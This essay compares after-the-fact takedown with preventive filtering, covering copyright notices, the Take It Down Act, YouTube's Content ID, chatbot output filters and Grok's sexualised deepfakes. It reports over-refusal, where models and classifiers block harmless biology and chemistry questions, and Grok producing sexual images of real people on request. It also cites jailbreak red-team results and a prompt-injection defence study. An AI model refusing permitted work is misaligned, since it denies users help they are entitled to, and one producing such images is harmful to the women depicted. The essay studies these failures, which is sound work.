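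According to Waugh's *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (2026), the British site Byline Times lost articles about Russia from search results in the same way in 2023. Press Gazette, the journalism magazine Waugh writes for, has also been a target, after publishing critical stories about Clickout Media, a company that promotes online casinos in search results. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) described the first false notice in April. In June, someone using the name DRF Corporation claimed that another of the stories copied a Reddit post, which was about a different subject. Google removed both stories from its results without telling the magazine and restored them a few days later. The name DRF Corporation appears on more than 10,000 requests, and nobody has shown publicly who sent them.

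Others have waited much longer. In October, the Helsinki Times (2026) said that false claims had kept some of its articles out of Google's results for months while its counter-notices sat in a queue. The motives for abuse vary. Activists accuse the governments of Nicaragua, Ecuador and Tanzania of using copyright claims against journalists, and Nicaraguan outlets lost videos for showing speeches by the country's president. Butler (2026) accuses American politicians of similar tactics in *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth*. An industry insider told Waugh that gambling sites use false notices to push competitors down the search results. Freelancers advertise takedowns for as little as €20 each.

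AI has made false notices easier to produce. Automattic, the company behind the blog host WordPress.com, received 838 unusable reports from a single copyright enforcement firm, Enforcity, in the second half of 2025. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) says that AI generated the notices, that the material in them wasn't on its services, and that the firm kept sending them after Automattic had repeatedly explained this. Automattic suspects that clients pay such firms by the report, regardless of quality. These notices didn't lead to any removals, but staff had to deal with them instead of genuine complaints.

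A sender with automated tools also needs very few successes. Pedro Dias, who used to work on search quality at Google, told Waugh that if someone sends 1,000 claims and ten work, the sender has won. According to research cited in Waugh's article, about 100 reviewers at Google handle more than a million requests a day. To read them all in an eight-hour day, each reviewer would have to spend less than three seconds per request.

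No one knows how common deliberate abuse is. Google says the vast majority of its removals come from senders with a record of valid requests, which is plausible given how many notices film and music companies send. The 10,000 requests under DRF's name would be less than 1% of a single day's total. But a small fraction of notices can hide much of the critical reporting about one company, because there may be only a few such articles.

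### The speech objection to the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act gives platforms a 48-hour deadline and immunity for good-faith removals, and American critics expect it to be easier to abuse than section 512. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, published the day the removal duty took effect, points out that the Act has no penalty for bad-faith requests and doesn't require platforms to hear appeals or restore anything. The article warns that this particularly endangers lawful material by sex workers and by gay and transgender people. It also notes that President Trump has promised to use the law against unflattering posts about himself.

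So far, all the official pressure has been towards removal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote to at least 15 companies before the deadline and sent warnings to a dozen the day after it, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The agency also opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore valid requests or provide no way to submit them (FTC, 2026). The Act gives no equivalent remedy to a person whose lawful picture is removed.

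Supporters emphasise the harm that slow removal does to victims. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson says the law gives people recourse against "digital exploitation and extortion". *The Take It Down Act Comes into Force* (2026), by the British online safety charity SWGfL, calls the law landmark legislation against a growing harm. The Techdirt article also accepts that the law could do a lot of good, because many victims fear that anyone who looks up their name will find the images.

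Removing first is defensible in these cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving a real victim's image up during a dispute does 100 times as much harm as wrongly removing a lawful one. Immediate removal is then the better policy if more than about 1% of requests are genuine. A counter-notice like the one in section 512 would put the image back online unless the victim went to court.

This argument justifies fast removal better than it justifies having no appeal afterwards. It also applies only to intimate images. A reviewer can see at once that a photograph of a politician giving a speech isn't one, so a false request to remove it should fail if anybody reviews it. Consent is much harder to judge, because a picture a performer published willingly may look exactly like one a former partner leaked. Performers therefore have more to fear from false requests than politicians' critics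 do, at least on platforms where people review requests.

No figures on abuse of the Act seem to be public yet. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish any, and only they know how many requests they have received, rejected or reversed. Techdirt asked them to include these numbers in their transparency reports by the end of 2026. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* argues that platforms should do more for victims than the law requires. It also calls for more openness, because abusive requests could discredit the Act as well as remove lawful material.

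### Which safeguards help

Section 512 penalizes false notices, but the penalties rarely matter. The victim has to prove that the sender knowingly lied, and several services told Urban and colleagues that the chance of winning was too small to justify a lawsuit. Google sued alleged abusers in 2023, but the problem has grown since, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026). Urban and colleagues want higher damages, an easier standard of proof and a rule that senders swear their claims are accurate. Critics reply that these changes would punish small copyright owners for clerical errors. The changes would also do little against an invented company with no address. Checking senders' identities would probably deter more abuse, as would limiting how many requests a new sender can file.

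Lowering the damages that services face could help more than raising the penalties for senders. In the video site example, cutting the maximum award from $150,000 to $5,000 would reduce the expected cost of refusing the doubtful notice from $150 to $5, about what it costs to remove the video. Urban and colleagues also propose reforming these awards, though copyright owners would then lose some of their power over services that ignore valid notices.

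The counter-notice would be more useful if platforms told people about complaints before removing their material and restored wrongly removed material without a wait of ten business days. An independent reviewer might also help. In a laboratory experiment, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had some participants act as platforms and others as creators. Under ordinary notice and takedown, the platforms removed too much and the creators seldom objected. The researchers then let creators pay a deposit to have an outside body decide, and the platform had to refund it if the creator won. With this option, platforms made fewer mistakes and more creators objected. Real users would still have to be able to afford the deposit, and pirates could use the procedure too.

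Public logs have the best record of exposing abuse. Tax Policy Associates found the 180 matching notices only because Google sends Lumen copies of the requests it receives, and a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of fake removal requests relied on the same archive, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Lumen Database Enables Wall Street Journal Investigation* (2020). By mid-2025, Lumen held about 43 million notices covering almost 10 billion web addresses, according to Bellingcat's *Lumen*. But contributing is voluntary, and Meta doesn't publish the requests it receives there. Lumen also controls who gets bulk access. Hacking But Legal's *Lumen’s Quiet Veto on DMCA Abuse Investigations* describes how Lumen turned down an investigator who wanted to study one prolific sender. A log helps journalists find abuse afterward, so it can't replace a check on each notice. A log of notices about intimate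 images would also have to hide the addresses to avoid leading people to the pictures.

### Can correction replace prevention for copyright?

Correction after the fact can replace preventive oversight for most copyright infringement. The harm is usually lost income, which money can repair, and major owners hire firms that search for infringements with software. Such firms and trade associations sent most of the requests that Urban and colleagues examined. Complaints should therefore cover a much larger share of infringements than of harms that people have to discover themselves. A service that removes something by mistake can usually restore it with little lasting damage, unless the material was news or an election advertisement.

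Correction works less well for independent artists. The composer Maria Schneider told the US Congress that repeatedly sending notices for the same files was ruining her business. The safe harbour usually prevents artists from getting damages from the service, and the uploader may be anonymous or have no money. Staydown, which blocks removed files from being uploaded again, would help her more than faster takedown, and some large platforms already compare uploads with copyrighted works automatically. Correction also works less well for films that leak before release, because much of their income may be lost before the first notice arrives.

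The same reasoning applies to most AI outputs that copy protected work. If someone posts a generated picture of a famous cartoon character, the owner can find it and have it removed like any other copy. The owner won't see a copy that stays in a private chat, but one user's copy seldom costs the owner much. If a model regularly reproduces whole songs or books for many users, the owner can't send notices about individual answers fast enough, and the developer has to change the model or filter its output.

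## What does preventive control miss, and what does it wrongly block?

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers in a day and 100 of them are harmful. An output filter catches 99% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It blocks 99 harmful answers and 9,999 good ones, so only about 1% of its blocks are correct. In a test on 100 harmful and 100 good answers, the same filter would make about two mistakes, and its developer would probably be very pleased with it.

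The filter does so badly because of the *base rate*, the share of all outputs that are harmful. Good answers outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one here, so even a small error rate on good answers produces far more wrong blocks than right ones. The table gives the share of blocks that are right for a filter that always catches 99% of harmful answers:

| Harmful answers per million | Filter wrongly flags 1% of good answers | Filter wrongly flags 0.05% |
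|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 95% |

Catching the one harmful answer the filter missed would not reduce the 9,999 wrong blocks. The developer can reduce them by making the filter more accurate on good answers, or by running it only on subjects where harmful requests are common.

A filter can be worth having even if nearly all the answers it blocks are good. In the example, it blocks 101 good answers for each harmful one, which is worthwhile if a harmful answer does more than 101 times as much harm as a good answer does good. If the filter wrongly blocks only 0.05% of good answers, both figures drop to about five.

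### When the model itself refuses

A model trained to decline harmful requests can also decline harmless ones. It often reacts to an alarming word instead of the meaning of the request, as when someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program. Röttger and colleagues identified this cause in 2024 with XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions written by hand, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026).

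Explaining a legitimate purpose to a model doesn't always reduce refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested small models that an organisation can run on its own computers, and found that they refused more often when told they were working in a criminal-law setting. It also describes a cybersecurity study in which telling the model that the user had authorisation made refusals more likely.

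The AI company Anthropic publishes both kinds of error for its Claude models. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports tests with harmful and harmless requests in 16 subject areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran the tests first on the bare model available to software developers, then on its chat site, where the model also receives standing instructions about safety. The separate filters Anthropic uses in its products were off both times.

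| Model | Harmful requests missed, bare model | Harmless requests refused, bare model | Harmful requests missed, chat site | Harmless requests refused, chat site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |

The safety instructions made every model miss fewer harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones. But developers can sometimes reduce both kinds of error at once. On the chat site, Fable 5.1 missed fewer harmful requests than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and also refused fewer harmless ones.

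All the harmless requests in these tests were on sensitive subjects, so the models probably refuse a smaller share of everyday questions. Anthropic also graded strictly, counting some answers that discouraged drug use as misses because they contained practical detail about it.

The models did much worse in longer conversations, in which a simulated user gradually steered towards something harmful. Without the chat site's instructions, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, give or take 14 percentage points, compared with 94% when it had them. Tests with single questions would have missed this weakness, since even without the instructions the model safely handled 99.3% of risky single requests on the same subject.

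An outside test on biology found far more mistakes than Anthropic's general test. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave three Claude models biological sequences, some of which coded for toxins, and recorded how often each model refused. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the benign sequences, while Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%. The difference between the two on toxins is small enough to be chance, but Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many benign sequences. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did not refuse any sequences of either kind.

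A high refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of safety. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on 141 biology research prompts, argues that this rate ranks leading models wrongly. The benchmark adds 15 prompts with no legitimate research purpose, and a well-designed model should refuse at least 95% of them. A model that declines these and answers ordinary research questions is better than one that declines everything, despite its lower refusal rate. *BioFirewall* points out that even a correct refusal may not show that the model recognised the danger.

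### What output filters cost

Anthropic adds separate filters against requests that could help someone make biological, chemical or similar weapons. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares two versions of these filters. The first, from 2025, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless questions and 23.7% to computing costs. The newer one refused 0.05% of harmless questions during a month of real use and added about 1% to computing costs.

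The saving comes mostly from checking in two stages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quick first check flags 5% of good answers. Refusing all of those would frustrate users, so a slower, more accurate filter rechecks them and wrongly rejects only 1%. Together the two stages block 0.05% of good answers, and the slower filter runs on only about one answer in 20. However, the second stage never receives harmful answers that the first one missed. To catch 99% of harmful answers overall, each stage has to catch about 99.5% of those it checks.

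In tests of the first version, 86% of attempts to get round the safeguards succeeded without the filter, and 4.4% succeeded with it. Testers of the newer version made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness. The results aren't directly comparable, because the first counts successful attempts and the second counts distinct weaknesses. Both come from people trying to beat the filter, so they don't measure the share of ordinary harmful requests it misses.

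A filter that rarely blocks harmless requests on average can still block them often for particular users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of its filter wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from a general exam, but 26.05% of those from an expert-level one. A chemist could find the filter almost unusable while most people never notice it. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink as filters improve.

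Claude Fable 5 had a much broader biology filter when Anthropic released it in 2026. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test from June, gave the model 120 ordinary exam questions. The filter blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about giraffes and natural selection. It blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions is a small sample, but the filter would have been very unlikely to block all of them if it blocked less than about 78% of such biology questions.

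Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. The update Anthropic announced in August reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and it doesn't show how many remain. Anthropic still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't use the model for much of their work.

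Anthropic made a similar choice about hacking. It says Fable 5.1's filters caught essentially every example in its own set of harmful cybersecurity requests. But it gave them a wide safety margin, so they block some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and they trigger more often than the filters on Opus 5.

### YouTube's copyright filter

YouTube launched its copyright filter, Content ID, in 2007, so it has a much longer record than any filter for AI outputs. Copyright owners supply copies of their music or films, and software compares them with the videos people upload. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, leave it up and take the advertising money, or just collect statistics on it.

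Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Only 4,454 copyright owners actively used the system, an average of about 560,000 claims each. In more than 90% of cases they took the advertising money and left the video up.

Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of the claims, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. When they appealed a loss, they won 75% of the time. About 10,700 claims reached the stage where the copyright owner must sue or drop the claim, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

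The dispute figures fit either a very accurate filter or a much less accurate one. If every undisputed claim were correct, only about 0.35% of claims would have been wrong, and uploaders would have overturned all those mistakes. But if 5% of claims were wrong, there would have been 125 million mistakes, and uploaders would have corrected only about 7% of them.

Video owners can have good reasons not to dispute a wrong claim. If a family video with background music earns no money, its owner loses nothing when someone else collects the advertising income. Professional creators have more at stake, but they depend on YouTube for their audience. Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* cites a paper in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, says these creators avoid anything that could jeopardize their accounts.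 Some let YouTube take away their income, or keep re-editing lawful videos until the filter accepts them.

Uploaders object far more often when a complaint removes the whole video. In 2025 they contested 9.9% of the removals that copyright owners requested through YouTube's public web form, about 20 times the rate for Content ID claims. This is partly because the form attracts more abuse. YouTube's staff judged more than 6% of the requests to be probable false claims of ownership. But uploaders also have a stronger reason to object to losing a video than to losing a few cents.

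Winning a dispute doesn't prove that the claim was wrong, either. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* explains that uploaders win because the claimant drops the claim or doesn't respond in time. A company with hundreds of thousands of claims may not bother to defend one worth a few cents. The first published figures show that millions of people think the filter has made a mistake, but not how many mistakes it makes. Paul Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, nevertheless took the figures as proof that it blocks too much.

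A better test is to upload videos whose copyright status is already known, as Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did with several thousand private videos in *Out of Tune?*. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. These percentages apply only to the videos in the test, so they don't mean that 45% of all claims are wrong. Still, they make it very unlikely that only disputed claims contain mistakes.

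Bechtold and colleagues consider the matching software advanced and mostly blame YouTube's rules on who may use it. The wrongful flags came largely from copyright trolls, who claim rights they don't have. Big record labels got better protection than independent ones, and the system didn't account for differences between countries' copyright laws. Better software alone wouldn't fix this, because a filter can recognise a recording perfectly and still enforce a false claim to own it.

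### Can a person check the outputs instead?

Human review of everything is usually too expensive. *YouTube's Private Little Law*, in The Wilson Quarterly, gives an older estimate that watching every video uploaded to YouTube would take more than 50,000 full-time reviewers. For the chatbot with a million answers a day, reviewing every answer at two minutes each and $30 an hour would cost $1 million a day. If reviewers caught 90 of the 100 harmful answers, each one caught would cost about $11,000.

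Reviewing only the answers the filter flags takes about 1% as much work as reviewing every answer. Reviewers would read 10,098 answers a day, of which 99 are harmful. If they caught 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly rejected 2% of the good ones, they would block 89 harmful answers and 200 good ones, so 31% of the blocked answers would be harmful, compared with 1% when the filter blocks everything it flags.

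The reviewers also let through ten harmful answers that the filter would have blocked, but users get almost 9,800 good answers they would otherwise have lost. Leaving aside wages and delay, review is better than blocking every flagged answer only if a harmful answer does less than about 1,000 times as much harm as a good answer does good.

Catching 90% may also be optimistic. Only about one in 100 flagged answers is harmful, so a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right about 99% of the time. Psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and that attention declines during a long watch. If tired reviewers catch only half, the system stops 50 harmful answers, while the filter alone would have stopped 99. To address this problem in baggage screening, some airports insert images of weapons into the scans, which keeps screeners alert and measures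 what they miss. An AI company could similarly plant known harmful answers among those that reviewers check.

Higher volume makes this worse. A reviewer who takes two minutes per answer can check 240 in an eight-hour day. If the company doubles the number of answers without hiring more reviewers, she has one minute for each, and the quickest way to keep up is to approve.

Published error rates can hide how much work a filter leaves to people. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a filter meant to protect AI agents from instructions hidden in the material they read. The filter sent 68.5% of all messages to a human reviewer. If those referrals count as catches, it caught 94.77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 11.70% of harmless messages. If only outright blocks count, it caught 0.80% of attacks and wrongly blocked 1.51% of harmless messages.

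In normal use the reviewer would get a smaller share of messages, because the figures imply that about 70% of the test messages were attacks. But the filter would still send the reviewer about one in ten harmless messages. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* recommends that developers publish this rate alongside the usual error rates.

Human approval works best when mistakes are common and the reviewer has the evidence needed to spot them. A caseworker checking Michigan's fraud findings, which were wrong 93% of the time, had both advantages. When someone checks a chatbot's account of a stranger's life, mistakes are less common, and she lacks the evidence to spot them unless she does the research herself.

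### The legal case against checking speech in advance

Lawyers call it *prior restraint* when the state forbids a publication before it appears. American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional, even where the state could punish the same words afterwards. In a trial after publication, everyone can read the words and examine their effects, which a censor has to predict. If he suppresses something harmless, the public never sees it and can't tell that he was wrong. He also has little reason to take risks, since people will blame him for what he lets through but seldom for what he stops. Even a ban that a court later lifts can delay news until it no longer matters.

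A trial can't undo some harms, so an order to keep a bomb recipe off the internet is easier to defend than one to keep an embarrassing story about a minister out of the newspapers.

A company that filters its own chatbot isn't imposing a prior restraint in this legal sense, because it isn't the state. The objection becomes a legal one when a government requires the filter, as happened in the EU with Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive. Article 17 makes large sharing platforms liable for users' infringements unless they make "best efforts" to prevent them. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the parts that in practice require platforms to check uploads.

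The Court agreed with Poland that the largest platforms would have to use automatic filters, and noted that nobody at the hearing had been able to name an alternative, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Article 17 survives, but freedom of expression safeguards are key*. It also agreed that this restricts freedom of expression, but it upheld the law in April 2022 because the duty comes with "the necessary safeguards", according to CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022).

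The CJEU's *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022) limits the filtering a government can demand. The court held that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it doesn't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material. Copyright owners must first give the platform the relevant information about their works. A platform can't be required to block content if it would have to assess independently whether that content is unlawful, so some infringements can be dealt with only after a complaint. Users must keep their right to quote, criticise and parody, and they must have a quick way to complain about a wrongful block, with a human making the decision.

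Content ID would have trouble meeting the first of these conditions if it flags close to 45% of lawful uploads, though most of its claims redirect money without blocking the video. A law requiring a filter like Fable 5's original one for biology would have the same problem. The Court was ruling on copyright, but its reasoning suggests that governments should require filters only for material that software can recognise as unlawful without investigating the facts.

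### When prevention is worth its cost

Prevention is easiest to justify when the harm is severe. The first version of Anthropic's filter wrongly blocked 26% of good answers to expert chemistry questions. At the base rate used above, a filter with that error rate would block about 2,600 good answers for each harmful one it stopped. That would be absurd for stopping insults, but reasonable if the harmful answer could help someone make a weapon that kills thousands.

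A blocked category also has to be clear enough for software to recognise. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for security flaws in a program's source code but blocks searches for them in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. Attackers often have only the compiled version, while defenders usually have the source. The rule inconveniences some honest researchers, but applying it doesn't require guessing anyone's motives. A filter against unfair criticism would have to distinguish it from fair criticism, and would probably block a lot of fair criticism too.

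Finally, blocking should do the user little harm. On most of its products, Anthropic sends blocked questions to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing them. If the weaker model's answers are 90% as useful, 101 wrongful blocks harm users about as much as losing ten good answers. This works well for a student asking about giraffes, but not for a vaccine researcher who needs the information the filter is meant to block. Anthropic therefore gives vetted life scientists access with looser filters, which reduces wrongful blocking where it does the most harm but requires the company to check who they are.

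## Can takedown deal with sexual deepfakes?

Sexual deepfakes look better suited to takedown than most harmful AI outputs. Once someone posts one on a public site, it has a URL and a host that can remove it. The woman it depicts has a strong reason to report it, and a reviewer can usually see at a glance what it shows. But until May 2026, no US federal law required platforms to remove such an image unless it infringed a copyright. An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests how much the lack of a legal requirement mattered.

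### The same pictures under two kinds of complaint

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make nude pictures of five invented women. They ran the pictures through facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, making 50 posts. They reported 25 posts on X's form for copyright infringement and the other 25 on its form for non-consensual nudity. Both kinds of report said that the sender did not consent to the photo and wanted it removed immediately.

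X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, and the fastest removal took about 13 hours. But all 25 pictures reported as non-consensual nudity were still online three weeks after the reports. X temporarily suspended the five accounts that received copyright complaints. It took no action against the other five, although its policy says that people who post such images face immediate and permanent suspension.

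Legal risk is the most likely explanation. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice risks losing its safe harbour, whereas ignoring a nudity complaint in 2024 broke only the platform's own rules. X also seems to have accepted the copyright claims without checking them, even though US copyright generally doesn't protect machine-generated pictures.

Few deepfake victims can honestly use the copyright form, because they didn't make the image. A woman who took the original photograph herself may have a claim, but if she files a complaint, X gives the name and address on it to whoever posted the picture.

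The experiment was small, and X handled the copyright complaints about each woman as a batch, so the 25 removals are closer to five separate decisions. The nudity form asks for official identification, which an invented woman can't have, so real victims may have more success with it. The posts also averaged only eight views in three weeks, and X might have reacted differently to a picture that 100,000 people had seen. A removal rate of zero may therefore be too pessimistic for real cases, though none of this is evidence that the nudity form works well.

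### The first months of the 48-hour rule

The Take It Down Act was meant to give a victim's complaint the same legal force as a copyright notice. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove a nonconsensual sexual image within 48 hours of a victim's complaint and look for identical copies. The FTC can seek fines from platforms that don't comply. Publishing such an image has also been a crime under the Act since May 2025, with up to two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a child.

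The duty to remove copies fixes a problem that Qiwei and colleagues noticed while preparing their experiment. When they reported one copy of a picture, X left an identical copy up, even if the same account had posted both. A victim whose picture appeared in 30 posts would have had to find and report all 30.

Takedown on request only works if victims can find out how to report a deepfake. The news site Indicator looked for reporting forms on 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline. By the last check, it had found a way to report a sexual deepfake on all of them except Apple's App Store, but some were hard to find. On Bluesky, a victim needed an account and had to look under "Adult content". Snap had an online form, but the options inside its app didn't mention deepfakes. A student at Cornell Tech found that ads for paid removal services can push the official forms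 down the search results.

Having a form doesn't guarantee that a platform acts on reports, as X showed in 2024. After its warnings in May, the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) in September, asking victims to name platforms that miss the deadline. The agency doesn't appear to have announced a case against any platform so far, and there seem to be no public figures on how many images platforms have removed under the Act or how quickly. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that she expects enforcement to depend on politics, and that platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, will face few consequences. She also shares the worry, discussed earlier, that people will use the Act against lawful material.

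Someone could settle much of this by repeating the 2024 experiment on X now that both kinds of complaint have a law behind them.

### Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Anyone on X can tag it in a public reply, and it answers in the same thread. In December 2025 xAI let it edit pictures, and users began asking it to undress women or put them in bikinis. According to Techdirt, Musk joined in with a picture of himself in a bikini, which he called "perfect".

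Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, cite two early estimates of how many undressed images Grok produced. On 7 January, Bloomberg reported that Grok was producing thousands an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total for the first weeks in the millions, including images of children.

Musk eventually said that people who used Grok to make illegal images would "suffer consequences". On 9 January X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced technical restrictions intended to stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) cites a Politico report that these restrictions did not apply to Grok's built-in assistant. The European Commission opened an investigation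 of X the same month. American police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children. Some victims have sued xAI, and in July xAI sued a user.

Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok still produced sexualised images of real people on request after the restrictions. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected about two million of its public conversations by checking its replies page at random times. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the pictures were still available in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. A researcher checked each of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with available pictures. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture, the share is 2.94%.

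The true share may be somewhat higher. Fontana and colleagues tested the AI model on 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it hadn't, and the results imply that it missed about one real case among the unflagged 100. If it missed one in every 100 unflagged conversations, there were roughly 470 more cases, and the share was about 4%. But a single person made the final judgments, and people disagree about which pictures count as sexualised.

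Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the January restrictions, so their study can't show whether the restrictions reduced the problem. The restrictions didn't end it, since such images appeared throughout the five weeks and their daily share once rose above 6%.

Four in five of the people in these images looked female. An estimated 23% were private individuals, but that figure is uncertain because the software that sorted people into categories such as celebrities and private individuals was right only 52% of the time.

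Many requests would also have looked harmless out of context. Users asked Grok to open a button, make a dress transparent or copy a costume from a second picture. More than half of the conversations involved a change into a sexualised outfit, and 42% involved removing clothes or showing more skin. The Take It Down Act covers nudity and sexual acts, so a woman whom Grok has shown in a bunny suit probably can't use it, however humiliating the picture is.

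### When making an image also publishes it

Fontana and colleagues describe how making and sharing a sexual deepfake used to take four steps. A person had to find a suitable program, collect photographs of the victim, generate the image in private and then post it. Many people presumably stopped before the last step. On X, one public reply to Grok does all of this. The photograph is often already on the site, and Grok posts the result where the victim's friends and followers may see it.

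This leaves no time to take the image down before other people see it. It may help in one respect, because a woman is more likely to notice an image under her own post than one in a private group. But somebody still has to report the image after it is public.

Prevention is easier when one company runs both the generator and the site, because it can see the original photograph, the request and the result before anyone else does. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking all three together before publication, since the request alone may reveal little.

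Sexualised images were also common enough for such a check to be fairly efficient. The earlier chatbot example assumed 100 harmful answers in a million, so about 99% of the filter's blocks were mistakes. With 300 harmful images in every 10,000, a filter with the same error rates would stop 297 of them and wrongly block 97 good ones. Even a much worse filter, which caught 90% of harmful images and wrongly blocked 5% of good ones, would block fewer than two good images for each harmful one. It would be worth using if a sexual deepfake did at least about twice as much harm as an ordinary edited picture does good.

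### Why matching copies doesn't stop new images

Platforms look for copies of a removed image by comparing digital fingerprints. Meta told Indicator that it uses this method to find identical copies of known intimate images and block new uploads of them. StopNCII, a service for victims, supplies fingerprints to participating platforms.

One simple way to fingerprint a picture is to shrink it to a grid of 64 grey squares and record whether each one is lighter or darker than the average. Saving the picture at lower quality might change two or three squares, so the software might treat two pictures as the same if no more than eight squares differ. Cropping or mirroring the picture can change far more than eight, and Qiwei and colleagues note that people easily get edited versions past these systems.

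Newly generated images are harder to match. If a man asks for another fake of the same woman in a different pose, most of the picture is new, and its fingerprint may be no closer to the old one than an unrelated photograph's would be. Allowing larger differences would produce too many false matches. If each square independently had a 50% chance of differing, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 squares on average. A platform that accepted up to 20 differences would match about one unrelated picture in 500 to any given fingerprint. With 1,000 fingerprints on file, most innocent uploads would match at least one.

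Suppose a man posts a new fake of his former girlfriend every day. She finds each one after a day, and the platform takes the full 48 hours to remove it. About three are online at any time. If the platform responded within an hour, there would be about one. Checking uploads for copies of removed pictures doesn't help, because no two of his pictures are alike. She has to keep looking for new ones as long as he keeps making them.

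Suspending the account of a man who makes sexual deepfakes of a woman would help her more than removing the pictures faster. In the Grok study, 839 users were responsible for the 1,526 cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of them, about 34 each. X could have found these accounts after the first few complaints. Suspension still corrects after the fact, but it prevents later images as long as the man doesn't open another account.

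### What happened on deepfake forums

The criminal penalties in the Take It Down Act might also discourage people from making deepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for such an effect on three large sites where people share or request deepfakes. They studied two events. The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known deepfake sites, closed on 5 May after a supplier withdrew its service.

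They used a *synthetic control* to estimate what would have happened without the two events. For each deepfake section, they built a weighted mix of the same site's other pornographic sections that closely matched its activity before the events. They took any gap that opened afterwards as their estimate of the effect. They left two of the sites unnamed to avoid sending them visitors.

| Section | Weekly posts compared with the estimate | Newly active contributors per week |
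|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | +111 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | +103 | +11 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | +17 (could be chance) | No reliable estimate |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 (could be chance) | No reliable estimate |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Unknown, as users are anonymous |

The researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as if the law had targeted it, to judge whether a gap could be due to chance. Site A's deepfake section diverged more than any of the other 26, which would happen by chance about one time in 27. The evidence from 4chan is weaker because they had only nine sections to compare there.

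Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved deepfake activity to other sites without suppressing it. They go too far in saying that the Act's passage caused the increases on Site B and 4chan. AI image tools were improving and spreading throughout 2025, which would have made deepfake sections grow faster than other pornography even without the Act. Former MrDeepfakes users also needed somewhere to go, and growth on Site A had already begun in March. The safer conclusion is that the law's passage didn't visibly deter people on these sites.

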